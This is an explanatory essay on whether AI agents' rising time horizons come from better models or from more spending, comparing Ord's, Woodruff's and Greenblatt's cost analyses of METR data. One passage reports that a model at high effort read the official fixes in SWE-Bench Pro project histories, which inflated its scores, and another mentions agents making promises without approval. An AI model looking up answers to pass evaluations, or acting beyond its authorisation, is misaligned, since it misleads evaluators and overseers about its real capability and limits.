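On a log-log plot of time horizon against cost, each fixed hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower hourly costs lie further to the left. The line for $10 an hour passes through one hour at $10 and eight hours at $80. The curve for human engineers roughly follows the line for $120 an hour, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves climb steeply and then flatten out.

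Ord calls the point where a model's hourly cost is lowest its "sweet spot". There the curve just touches a line of constant hourly cost and has the same slope, 1, so 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by 1%. Up to that point the horizon grows faster than spending, so the hourly cost falls, and beyond it the horizon grows more slowly than spending and the hourly cost rises.

Strictly, the sweet spot comes a little after diminishing returns set in, which is where Ord places it. Returns start to diminish when each extra dollar buys less additional horizon than the dollar before. The average horizon per dollar keeps improving after that, and reaches its best value, the sweet spot, when an extra dollar buys no more than the average.

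Ord also defines a saturation point, where the plateau starts. He puts it where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. Doubling the cap at that slope would lengthen the horizon by 7% and raise the hourly cost by 87%. Ord admits that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves look flat.

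### Ord's figures

| Model | Where on its curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Any length | $120 |

Multiplying each hourly cost by its horizon gives back the cap. GPT-5 needed a cap of about $10 to reach a horizon of 45 minutes and $240 to reach two hours, which is roughly 25 times as much for less than three times the horizon. At its full horizon, o3 had a cap of $525 for a task it would fail half the time.

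Ord then plotted hourly cost against time horizon across the models. At the sweet spots he found a weak but clear tendency for models with longer horizons to cost more per hour, and the saturation points showed a similar pattern. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that some models already cost nearly as much as people. If so, the models at the top of METR's chart would show what is possible rather than what is practical, and practical uses would lag further and further behind the chart as people waited for each new capability to become affordable.

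Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord's figures can't show how long they would have to wait for the same work to get cheaper, because every model in his analysis was state of the art at its release.

Rising hourly costs would also matter less if the value of an hour's work rose too. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion of Ord's essays, Ben West, a co-author of METR's original study, questioned the assumption that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. An agent that can finish a whole project may be worth far more than one that can only do each hour of it separately. West asked for evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities. Ord replied by criticising OpenAI's argument that more computation leads to proportionally more revenue, but gave no such evidence.

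### Ord's own doubts

Ord listed several weaknesses in his analysis. It covered few models, and they may not have been representative. Late upticks in some curves made it hard to say where a plateau began. He had judged the trend by eye, without fitting a line or calculating a correlation. He had also plotted costs against horizons instead of release dates, although his question was about change over time. Grok 4 is much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet both cost 40 cents an hour at their sweet spots.

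Ord worried most about the prices. METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, and he was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. He thought the true costs could be several times lower and advised against relying heavily on the finding that some agents cost as much as people.

In an appendix, he checked METR's later chart for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which counts tokens instead of dollars and so doesn't depend on prices. Models with longer horizons used more tokens there too. The gap between OpenAI's models and the rest was smaller, which supports his suspicion about the prices, but token counts on this chart aren't strictly comparable between models.

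By February 2026, Ord was describing the result more cautiously. In the discussion thread with Tremlett, he said METR's limited data had given him only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

### What successful runs cost

Anders Cairns Woodruff replied in March 2026 with an analysis on Redwood Research's blog. He used METR's records of individual runs instead of the curves. The records list each run's token count, whether the agent succeeded, and what it would have cost to have a person do the task. For each run, Woodruff estimated the price of the tokens and divided it by the human cost to get a cost ratio.

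A cost ratio is an hourly cost divided by a person's hourly wage, so when the wage is constant, a flat cost ratio means a flat hourly cost. At the wage of $143.61 an hour METR used in its original study, a cost ratio of 3% is about $4.30 an hour. GPT-5's $120 an hour in Ord's analysis would be a cost ratio of 84%.

For each model, Woodruff selected successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon, that means tasks of roughly 95 to 155 minutes. The median cost ratio of these runs was around 3% for recent frontier models. It showed no upward trend across models whose horizons ranged from minutes to hours, and narrower and wider selections gave similar results. At the 80% horizon, o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive, but there was still no upward trend.

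Woodruff compared successful runs on tasks of different lengths and found that the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. If models got their longer horizons from a few very expensive successes on long tasks, the ratio would have risen. The comparison leaves out tasks under a minute and a half, most of which METR had run in a different scaffold.

This doesn't mean that agents work more efficiently on longer tasks, because they complete fewer of them and, as Woodruff acknowledges, probably the ones that are cheap for an agent. Suppose half of eight-hour tasks would take an agent $8 of tokens and the other half $80, and it completes only the $8 tasks. At $120 an hour for a person, its successes have a cost ratio of 0.8%, but that figure leaves out the $80 tasks. The low ratio still suggests that the agent's horizon is not based on expensive successes.

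### Why a cap overstates the cost of a task

Woodruff's main objection is that the cap a model needs for a two-hour horizon isn't the same as the cost of a two-hour task. METR fits the horizon to results from tasks of every length, so successes on eight-hour tasks also lengthen it, and the cap has to be high enough to pay for them. Ord then divides that cap by the horizon, which is much shorter than the tasks that made such a high cap necessary.

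The imaginary agent from the earlier token-budget example shows how large the error can be. It has a four-hour horizon and needs one million tokens per human hour for each success. If a million tokens costs $1, every success costs $1 per human hour, however long the task. The suite's longest tasks take 32 hours, so a $32 cap would not prevent any successes.

| Cap per run | Fitted horizon | Cap divided by horizon | Cost of successes per human hour |
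|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1.7 hours | $1.18 | $1.00 |
| $8 | 3.1 hours | $2.58 | $1.00 |
| $32 | 4.0 hours | $8.00 | $1.00 |

Ord's method makes this agent look almost seven times as expensive per hour at a four-hour horizon as at 1.7 hours, although its costs have not changed.

Woodruff found the same problem in GPT-5's data. The median cost of GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a spending cap of more than $10. To find out which tasks accounted for the horizon's growth, Woodruff raised the cap in steps. At each step, Woodruff removed the newly successful runs on tasks in one range of lengths, refitted the curve and measured how far the horizon fell. Below $1, most of the growth came from tasks of under 16 minutes. Above $10, it came mainly from tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which lifted the horizon from about 2 hours to about 3.5.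 Woodruff argues that Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a 1.6-hour horizon.

Across models, dividing the cap by the horizon gave $5 to $59 an hour, which was 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successes near each model's horizon. These ratios don't apply exactly to Ord's figures, because Woodruff used the cap at which a model reached 95% of its full horizon instead of Ord's saturation point. When costs vary a lot, a cap will also be far above the median because it has to cover unusually expensive successes. But even with Ord's kind of calculation, every model in Woodruff's data came out well below Ord's figure of $120 an hour for an engineer.

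### When the cap is what a user pays

Ord's figure is close to the truth for a user who gives every task the same high cap. Suppose someone uses the imaginary agent for four-hour tasks with a cap of $32. Each success costs $4, but if failed runs continue to the cap, each failure costs $32. With one failure for every success, the user pays $36 per completed task, or $9 per human hour, compared with $8 by Ord's method.

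A user who knew that the tasks took about four hours could set the cap at $4 instead. The agent would complete the same tasks, at a cost of $8 per completed task, or $2 per human hour. METR (2026), in its review of capability metrics, similarly distinguishes between using an agent with the same budget for every task and using it with an average budget that is adjusted to each task's difficulty.

Real users fall between these two cases. They often have a rough idea of how long a task would take a person, but not of how many tokens an agent will need. Someone with a mix of tasks of unknown length is closer to Ord's calculation than you would expect from Woodruff's 3%. Even then, they don't have to pay for attempts at tasks far beyond the agent's horizon, and those attempts account for much of the cap.

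### Does Ord's trend survive?

Ord's method overstates some models' costs more than others', which can distort the trend. If it made every model look 20 times too expensive, newer models would still look more expensive than older ones by the right factor. But Woodruff's range of 9 to 64 times means that two models with identical costs could appear to differ sevenfold. With so few models on the chart, that is enough to create or hide a trend.

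The prices are a bigger problem for Ord's upward pattern, which depends largely on the high costs of o3 and GPT-5, the two models whose prices METR had estimated from o1's. Ord's figures imply that GPT-5 needs a cap of $240 to reach a two-hour horizon, but in Woodruff's analysis it reached it with about $10. Part of the difference arises because Woodruff used METR's enlarged suite, on which GPT-5 has a longer horizon. Still, Ord's guess that these models were really several times cheaper looks right.

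The sweet spots are more reliable than the saturation points. In the imaginary example, the $2 cap gave an hourly cost only 18% too high, because few of the successes within that cap were on tasks much longer than the horizon. Woodruff also suspects that the bias is smaller at the sweet spots. The remaining evidence for Ord's case is therefore a weak correlation among the sweet spots, one of which, o3's $40, depends on o1's prices.

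The curves also don't show the best an agent could do with each budget. Ryan Greenblatt pointed this out a month before Woodruff's reply, in the discussion below *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026), and Ord agreed. The hourly costs at Ord's sweet spots are therefore more likely too high than too low.

The left-hand side of the curves suggests the same thing. Ord estimated by eye that some of them start with a slope of 5 or more, so doubling the spending would multiply the horizon by at least 32. Work doesn't usually get easier that quickly, but agents that leave an essential part of each task until late in the run would produce such a slope, because an early cut-off leaves them with almost nothing.

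Ord replied to Greenblatt that even when a new model does better than an old one at every budget, its sweet spot and saturation point can still be more expensive per hour. This is true of saturation points, because a better model may keep improving up to a much higher budget and so plateau at a higher hourly cost. But its sweet spot can't be more expensive. If the new model has at least as long a horizon at the budget of the old model's sweet spot, its hourly cost there is no higher, and its own sweet spot is at least as cheap.

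If hourly costs at the sweet spot rise from one model to the next, the new model must do worse than the old one at some budgets. Ord saw this on METR's token chart, where o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 with few tokens. A user with short tasks could keep using o1. As long as the old model stays on sale at the same price, the cheapest available hour of work doesn't become more expensive.

### How far to trust the 3%

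Woodruff's main result leaves out failed runs, which make up about half of all runs at the 50% horizon. When Woodruff included them, the median cost ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive. It hardly changed for most other models, and there was still no upward trend. Those three are older models, so the extra cost of failures doesn't seem to have been growing.

But a median can miss the cost of failures. If six of ten runs succeed at $1 each and four fail at $10 each, the median cost is $1 with or without the failures. The ten runs cost $46 in total, or $7.67 per success. At its 50% horizon, an agent fails about once for every success. If a successful run costs 3% of a person's wages for the same task, the cost per success including failures is 6% of those wages when failures cost the same as successes, and 33% when they cost ten times as much.

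Some failures are expensive, as on Li and colleagues' long terminal tasks, but Woodruff argues that companies can avoid much of this cost by setting a low cap that still allows most of the successes. That is reasonable when successes are cheap, though the cost ratio would still be higher than 3%.

The token prices are approximate too. For most runs, METR's data give only total tokens, with no breakdown into input and output. Woodruff multiplied the total by the average of the two list prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Vals AI's *GPT 5.1 Codex Max* (2025) lists $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which average about $5.63. If all the tokens were output, the true cost would be 1.8 times Woodruff's estimate. If nearly all were input, it would be about 22% of the estimate, and lower still with a discount for cached input.

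The imaginary 100-step run from earlier used 10.15 million tokens, only half a percent of them output. At these prices, the three ways of calculating its cost give very different results:

| Method | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Average of the two prices for all tokens | $57.09 |
| Separate prices for input and output | $13.13 |
| Separate prices, with cached input at a tenth of the input price | $1.99 |

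If METR's runs were like this one, agents would be much cheaper than Woodruff estimated. But Woodruff compared the estimates with exact costs for a few tasks and found them reasonably close, so METR's runs may have been different. Any error is also more likely to overstate agents' costs than understate them, so it doesn't undermine the finding that successful runs cost far less than people.

The averaging could still distort the trend if the mix of tokens changed over time. It would understate the costs of models that write long chains of reasoning, because they use more output, and overstate the costs of agents that work for many steps, because they reread longer transcripts. Newer models tend to do both, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. OpenRouter also charged twice as much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Anthropic did, which makes that older model look more expensive and could hide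 a small rise in costs since then.

METR also ran the models in different scaffolds, and Woodruff couldn't find data that held the scaffold fixed. Woodruff argues that scaffolds would have to change costs manyfold to affect the trend noticeably. METR's scaffold used extra tokens with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which made a newer model look more expensive and would have exaggerated any rise in cost. But if some of the older models ran in wasteful scaffolds, the results could hide a moderate rise.

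There were also few tasks near any one model's horizon. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Woodruff's selection spans about a third of that range on a logarithmic scale, so it would include around five of those tasks if they were evenly spread. The suite has grown since then, but a median can still depend heavily on which few tasks fall inside the selection.

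Woodruff's data are good evidence against hourly costs rising as fast as horizons, which grew more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models. They are much weaker evidence against a slow rise, because the approximate prices, different scaffolds and small samples could easily hide a doubling of the hourly cost over two years.

The cost ratio can also stay flat while token use rises, if the price per token falls fast enough to offset the increase. A flat ratio therefore can't show how much of the growth in horizons came from extra computation.

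### What the two methods measure

| | What it divides | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's hourly cost | The cap a model needs to reach a horizon, by that horizon | How much every run must be allowed to spend, per hour of published horizon |
| Woodruff's cost ratio | Spending on a successful run near the horizon, by a person's wages for the task | What a typical success costs compared with a person |
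| Cost per success | Spending on all runs, by the number of successes | What a user should expect to pay for a completed task |

Errors in the time horizon affect the two methods differently. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026). If a model's true horizon is half the published one, its hourly cost by Ord's method is twice as high. The same error would have led Woodruff to select tasks of the wrong length, but the result would probably not have changed much, because cost ratios don't rise with task length.

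Ord has also estimated cost in a way closer to Woodruff's. A participant in the Tremlett and Ord thread asked what a one-minute task at 99% reliability would cost if an agent could do a 70-minute task at 50% reliability for $100. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and Ord answered that the short task should cost a seventieth as much, or $1.43. This is the right way to estimate the cost of running the agent on the task, and it makes cost depend on the task's length rather than on the cap.

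Ord commented on a draft of Woodruff's reply but doesn't necessarily accept its conclusions. Woodruff's is the better of the two methods for estimating what an hour's worth of work costs, because it starts from what agents actually spent on tasks of known length. To find the cost of a completed task, someone still needs to calculate total spending per success at each model's horizon, pricing input and output tokens separately.

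### Newer models

Both analyses predate the models released in the second half of 2026, and both are hard to extend. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is so wide that it alone would make an hourly cost calculated by Ord's method uncertain by a factor of 12. Woodruff's method requires several successes on tasks close to the horizon, and before the November update METR had few tasks as long as the newest models' horizons.

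Costs on a shared set of tasks give a rougher comparison. When two models attempt the same tasks, the number of human hours is the same for both, so the ratio of their costs per run equals the ratio of their costs per human hour attempted. GPT-6 Astra cost nearly six times as much per task as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on Li and colleagues' long terminal tasks, and about seven times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol on *PhysDesignBench*'s engineering tasks, for almost the same score.

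These figures show that the most capable model can be far more expensive per hour than a slightly weaker one, but not that hourly costs at the horizon have risen. Each figure compares models at a single task length, and a model with a longer horizon might spend proportionally more or less on tasks near its own limit than these figures suggest. A buyer could also try the cheaper model first and use GPT-6 Astra only for the tasks the cheaper model fails.

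## Do longer horizons come from better models or from more spending per task?

Until early 2026, longer horizons came mostly from better models rather than more spending, if spending is measured as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. It is harder to say how much of the growth depended on extra computation, since newer models are better partly because they can make use of more tokens.

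The answer affects forecasts. The essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that progress should soon return to its pre-2024 pace if Ord is right that inference spending drove the recent growth. Horizons would then grow a little over threefold per year instead of eightfold.

### Larger tasks and larger shares

In February 2026, Greenblatt distinguished two reasons why AI agents are getting more expensive to run. Agents now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Agents may also cost more to run on tasks of a given size, which would raise their cost as a fraction of the human cost. Only the second reason brings agents closer to being too expensive to use.

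Greenblatt describes each model with a frontier, a curve showing the longest horizon it can reach at each level of spending. Spending means the cost of tasks exactly as long as that horizon, which avoids the problem that inflated Ord's hourly costs. A person's frontier is a straight line because doubling the wages buys twice the hours. Greenblatt expects a model's frontier to start out much the same way and then flatten as tasks become too hard for the model.

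The distinction is easier to see with the cost ratio on the horizontal axis. An imaginary model needs $3.60 for a one-hour task and $7.20 for a two-hour one. Both are 3% of the cost of a person paid $120 an hour, so this part of the frontier is a vertical line at 3%. To reach two and a half hours, the model needs $36, which is 12% of the $300 a person would cost. Beyond two hours, the frontier therefore bends to the right and rises slowly.

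A better model might reach six hours at the same 3% of human cost. It would cost three times as much in dollars, but Greenblatt wouldn't attribute the gain to spending, because the agent is no closer to costing as much as a person and the next model could repeat the improvement. Moving to the right along a frontier, by contrast, can't go on for long, because the cost ratio can rise only 33-fold from 3% before a person is cheaper.

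Inference at 3% of the human cost leaves less room to increase spending than it seems. Greenblatt suggests that for some work that is easy to check, eight times as much inference might double the horizon. A human would cost twice as much for tasks twice as long, so the ratio of inference cost to human cost would quadruple. Starting from 3%, it would reach 100% after about two and a half doublings of the horizon, or ten months at one doubling every four months.

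Greenblatt's post states that its charts use invented data, so they can't show which kind of growth took place. Greenblatt suspected that in 2025 models had mostly reached longer horizons at a similar cost ratio. Exceptions probably included some of the advances behind AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which relied on much more inference relative to human cost.

The distinction also depends on human cost being a fair measure of a task's size. Greenblatt thinks it probably is in most areas, though not for any deep reason. Human cost may work less well for vaguely specified tasks, where an experienced employee can rule out approaches that an agent would use tokens trying.

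### Splitting a fourfold gain

Suppose a new model replaces the one in the example. The table shows the horizon each model can reach at two cost ratios, and what a task of that length costs.

| | 3% of human cost | 12% of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 hours ($7.20) | 2.5 hours ($36.00) |
| New model | 6 hours ($21.60) | 8 hours ($115.20) |

If evaluators ran the old model at a cost ratio of 3% and the new one at 12%, they would report that the horizon had grown fourfold, from two hours to eight. Spending per task would have grown sixteenfold, but only a factor of four would come from the higher cost ratio. The other factor of four would come from the task being four times as long.

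The gain in the horizon can be split in a similar way:

$$\frac{8}{2} = \frac{6}{2}\times\frac{8}{6} = 3\times 1.33$$

The new model triples the horizon at the same cost ratio. Quadrupling the cost ratio then lengthens that horizon by a third. On a logarithmic scale, the new model accounts for 79% of the growth.

This calculation changes the model first and the spending second. Doing it in the other order uses the old model's curve:

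$$\frac{8}{2} = \frac{2.5}{2}\times\frac{8}{2.5} = 1.25\times 3.2$$

The two results are close here, but only because of the horizon I chose for the old model at 12%.

 The table shows how the split changes if the old model does better or worse with the extra money.

| Old model's horizon at 12% | Gain from spending | Gain from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.00× | 4.0× |
| 2.5 hours | 1.25× | 3.2× |
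| 4 hours | 2.00× | 2.0× |

Both orders are valid, but they measure different things. The new model's curve shows that a buyer who refuses to pay more than 3% would give up a quarter of the eight-hour horizon. The old model's curve shows how much of the gain was already available, before the new model came out, by spending more on the old one.

The two orders give the same split only if extra spending helps both models in the same proportion. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve mainly in reach and reliability and less in efficiency, which is why they often gain more from large budgets. A split along the new model's curve will therefore tend to attribute more of the gain to spending.

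For the same reason, a single efficiency factor can't describe the progress. METR's review of capability metrics notes that such a factor would be enough if each new model did everything its predecessor could at a fixed fraction of the cost. But new models seem to achieve some results that earlier ones could hardly have achieved at any price. If the old model never gets past a time horizon of two hours, no multiple of its budget would let it match a new model that does.

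### What reinforcement learning buys

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and successful reasoning is made more likely. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that this training helps mainly by making longer outputs useful, so most of its benefit requires spending more on inference every time the model is used.

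In one early example, reinforcement learning raised a model's scores noticeably even when the chain of thought stayed the same length. It also let the model make good use of chains about 30 times as long, which raised the scores much more. By Ord's estimate, the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than the models they were built on. But if most of the headline performance needs 30 times as much inference, using a model at that level costs 30 times as much, and this cost can't be spread across customers as the cost of training can.

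Ord then compared the two uses of computation by looking at charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used for inference. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each axis appears to cover a hundredfold range.

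| Hundredfold increase in | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | about 20% | about 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 33% | about 66% |

The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A developer would need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. More generally, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by *R* gives about the same gain as multiplying inference compute by √*R*.

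The estimate depends on how one reads the charts. If 100 times more training adds 33 points, then adding 60 points takes about 4,300 times more, less than half of Ord's figure. A later OpenAI chart supports a figure closer to 10,000, since accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same performance, as the rule predicts for a model with a tenth of the reinforcement learning.

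Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training at first, because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised the total by about 10%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that developers were close to that point and would have to rely more on longer outputs.

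This argument is hard to weigh against the claim that models improved because, in the two-factor arithmetic, the split between better models and more spending depends on which model's curve is used. The original model couldn't make good use of 30 times as many tokens, so extra spending gains almost nothing along its curve, and nearly all of the improvement is attributed to the new model. If the reasoning model's curve is used instead, most of the gain comes from spending. Ord is right that users have to keep paying for the gain, but they couldn't have bought it before the reasoning model existed.

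Ord's evidence also comes from tests with questions of fixed difficulty. An AIME problem takes a person the same time however many tokens the model uses, so at constant prices, a hundredfold increase in tokens raises the ratio of the model's cost to a person's a hundredfold. When time horizons grow, the tasks get longer too, and some of the extra tokens are needed for the extra work. The AIME charts can't show how large that part is.

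### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 and accepted much of the argument. It agreed that if a model can solve a task at all, more inference often seems to improve results more efficiently than more reinforcement learning. It also agreed that reinforcement learning makes new tasks solvable, including many of METR's, largely by letting models use longer outputs, but added that these harder tasks often need more steps in any case.

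Epoch AI disagreed about how long the burden lasts, because the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. It also objected that the data behind the 10,000-fold estimate are thin. Ord had read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Epoch AI advised taking the figure "with a grain of salt".

Better training methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI cites a study in which one method of reinforcement learning improved results more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a common alternative, though the study used far less computation than OpenAI used for o1 and o3. If a better method doubled the slope in Ord's comparison, matching 100 times more inference would take 100 times more training instead of 10,000. The estimate is therefore too sensitive to the slope to be used for forecasting.

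Epoch AI also mentions signs that models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, apparently for reasons other than reinforcement learning. That improvement wouldn't require users to pay for longer outputs. But neither side measured how much of the growth in time horizons came from longer outputs.

### Horizons under a spending cap

Woodruff tested this more directly using METR's data. If models reached recent horizons by spending a growing share of what a human would cost, progress should look much slower when only cheap successes count. Woodruff therefore calculated an affordable horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a set ratio of model cost to human cost.

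The calculation uses two logistic curves. One gives the chance that the model completes a task of a given length, and the other gives the chance that a successful run costs less than the cap. Multiplying them gives the chance of an affordable success:

$$P(\text{affordable success}) = P(\text{success})\times P(\text{under the cap}\mid\text{success})$$

A single curve wouldn't work, because success becomes rarer on longer tasks while the remaining successes tend to have lower cost ratios.

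For example, an agent with a four-hour horizon and *β* = 1 completes 67% of two-hour tasks. If three quarters of those successes cost less than the cap, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task for less than the cap. Its affordable horizon is then two hours, as long as that chance stays below 50% on longer tasks.

Woodruff tested spending caps from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost. The lowest cap is about $4.50 per hour of human work at METR's wage figure. For models released since 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or held to 1/32 of human cost. At 80% reliability, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

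The trend at a fixed cap corresponds to the first factor in the arithmetic, the gain from a better model at an unchanged cost ratio. Even if the tightest cap produced the slowest of these trends and unlimited spending produced the fastest, growth under that cap would account for about 91% of total growth on a logarithmic scale. If the newest models had reached their horizons through runs costing 10% or 20% of a person's wages, the capped trend would have been much slower.

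But the cost ratio could have risen a lot without reaching the cap. If the cost of a typical success had gone from 0.1% to 2% of human cost, nearly all successes would still have counted as affordable. Woodruff also found that the median cost ratio near the horizon hasn't risen, which makes such a large increase unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

The test, like a flat cost ratio, doesn't show how much computation the models used, so it is compatible with Ord's claim that reinforcement learning works mainly through longer outputs. It also leaves out the cost of failed runs, and the tightest caps exclude some models, so the trends under those caps are based on fewer data points.

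On the other hand, METR's agents weren't trying to save money, so the true affordable horizons may be longer than Woodruff's estimates.

### One model at several effort settings

Developers now let users set a model's reasoning effort. Comparing one model's results on the same tasks at different settings isolates the effect of spending. The human cost of each task is also fixed, so tripling the cost of a run triples the ratio of AI cost to human cost.

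Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models this way. The models often, but not always, solved more tasks at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high. Those eight losses may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each task only once per setting. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as chance would predict.

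Raising the effort setting had a clearer effect on cost. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. The agent took nearly twice as many steps and reread a longer transcript at each one. Across all the models and benchmarks, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest on tasks that didn't need it.

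Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from access to the answers. The original test environment included project histories that could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the histories and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Measuring the returns to spending therefore requires checking that the model isn't using the extra tokens to look up an existing fix.

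Extra spending can be more effective when it is reserved for retrying failed tasks. Sun and colleagues simulated a policy that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if a reliable check shows that the first attempt failed. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Some of the gain comes from having a second attempt, but running a model at a fixed effort setting evidently doesn't achieve the best success rate possible for a given cost.

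*Bench the Weights* (2026), which tests models on debugging neural networks, found no consistent benefit from higher effort settings across seven models. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 50% at extra-high effort and 49% at low. But each attempt had a 25-minute limit, so a model that reasoned for longer had less time to act. The differences between settings were also often no larger than the noise.

On *CoworkerBench*, which simulates a working day in an organisation, higher effort reduced failures to do something necessary by 30%, but reduced failures to hold back, such as making a promise without approval, by only 10%.

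These results suggest that spending more per task often helps a given model only a little on tasks of moderate length. However, none of the three studies measured time horizons, and a larger budget tends to help most on the longest tasks.

### Will longer tasks stay cheap?

METR's researchers have not treated cost as a major part of the trend. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein said that recent agents had a limit of about 8 million tokens. He didn't have exact costs, but said this made the agents at least ten times cheaper on the longer tasks than a person with the relevant expertise.

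A rough calculation supports the estimate for long tasks. At $5.63 per million tokens, the average of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's two list prices, 8 million tokens cost $45. At the wage METR uses, that is 4% of the human cost of an eight-hour task, 16% for a two-hour task and 63% for a half-hour task. An agent that used its whole budget would cost less than a tenth as much as a person only on tasks longer than about three hours.

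Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using extra computation, and thought it would then be important to measure cost and success together. Rein also said horizons might have grown exponentially because spending on training has. In that case, better models would also depend on rising spending, although developers pay to train a model once and can spread that cost over every use.

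In the February 2026 discussion with Tremlett, Ord predicted that growth would slow appreciably from 2027 rather than in 2026, with the boost from scaling up computation perhaps halving. He added that METR's horizons might keep rising in the meantime, partly through more inference spending, because the benchmark isn't sensitive to cost. Horizons were still doubling every four months shortly before METR's November 2026 update. That is consistent with both Ord's forecast and steady improvement in the models, so the pace in 2027 will be a better test.

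## How fast does a given level of performance get cheaper?

The cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The rate for long agent tasks is much less certain and could be closer to threefold a year. Ord predicted that practical uses of AI would lag behind the time-horizon chart, and how long they lag depends on how fast prices fall.

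### Tracking the cost of a fixed score

Price comparisons used to be based on the price per token. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* (2025) reported that the token price of matching an older model's score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. But a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to run if it needs a long chain of reasoning for every answer. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the study didn't account for this.

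*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, measured the cost per question on five benchmarks. For each score, it looked for the cheapest way to reach that score at successive dates. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the search covered different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. The result is the lowest cost available at each date, not what a typical user pays.

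Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give these rates:

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games of skill | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score that a model has just reached for the first time | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

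The slowdown may occur because a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a new level of performance. Once competitors catch up, prices drop quickly, then more slowly because less of the premium remains.

In the main example, the cost fell faster than average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

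Roodman and Bye consider their numbers reasonably representative but warn against reading them as exact. An independent estimate in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the uncertainty. It used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and compared models that offered the best score for their price. The cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On problems modelled on the AIME mathematics competition, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (interval 5.3 to 26).

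### Where the savings come from

A buyer can pay less per token because a provider cuts the price of an existing model, or because a smaller, cheaper model can now do what only a large one could before.

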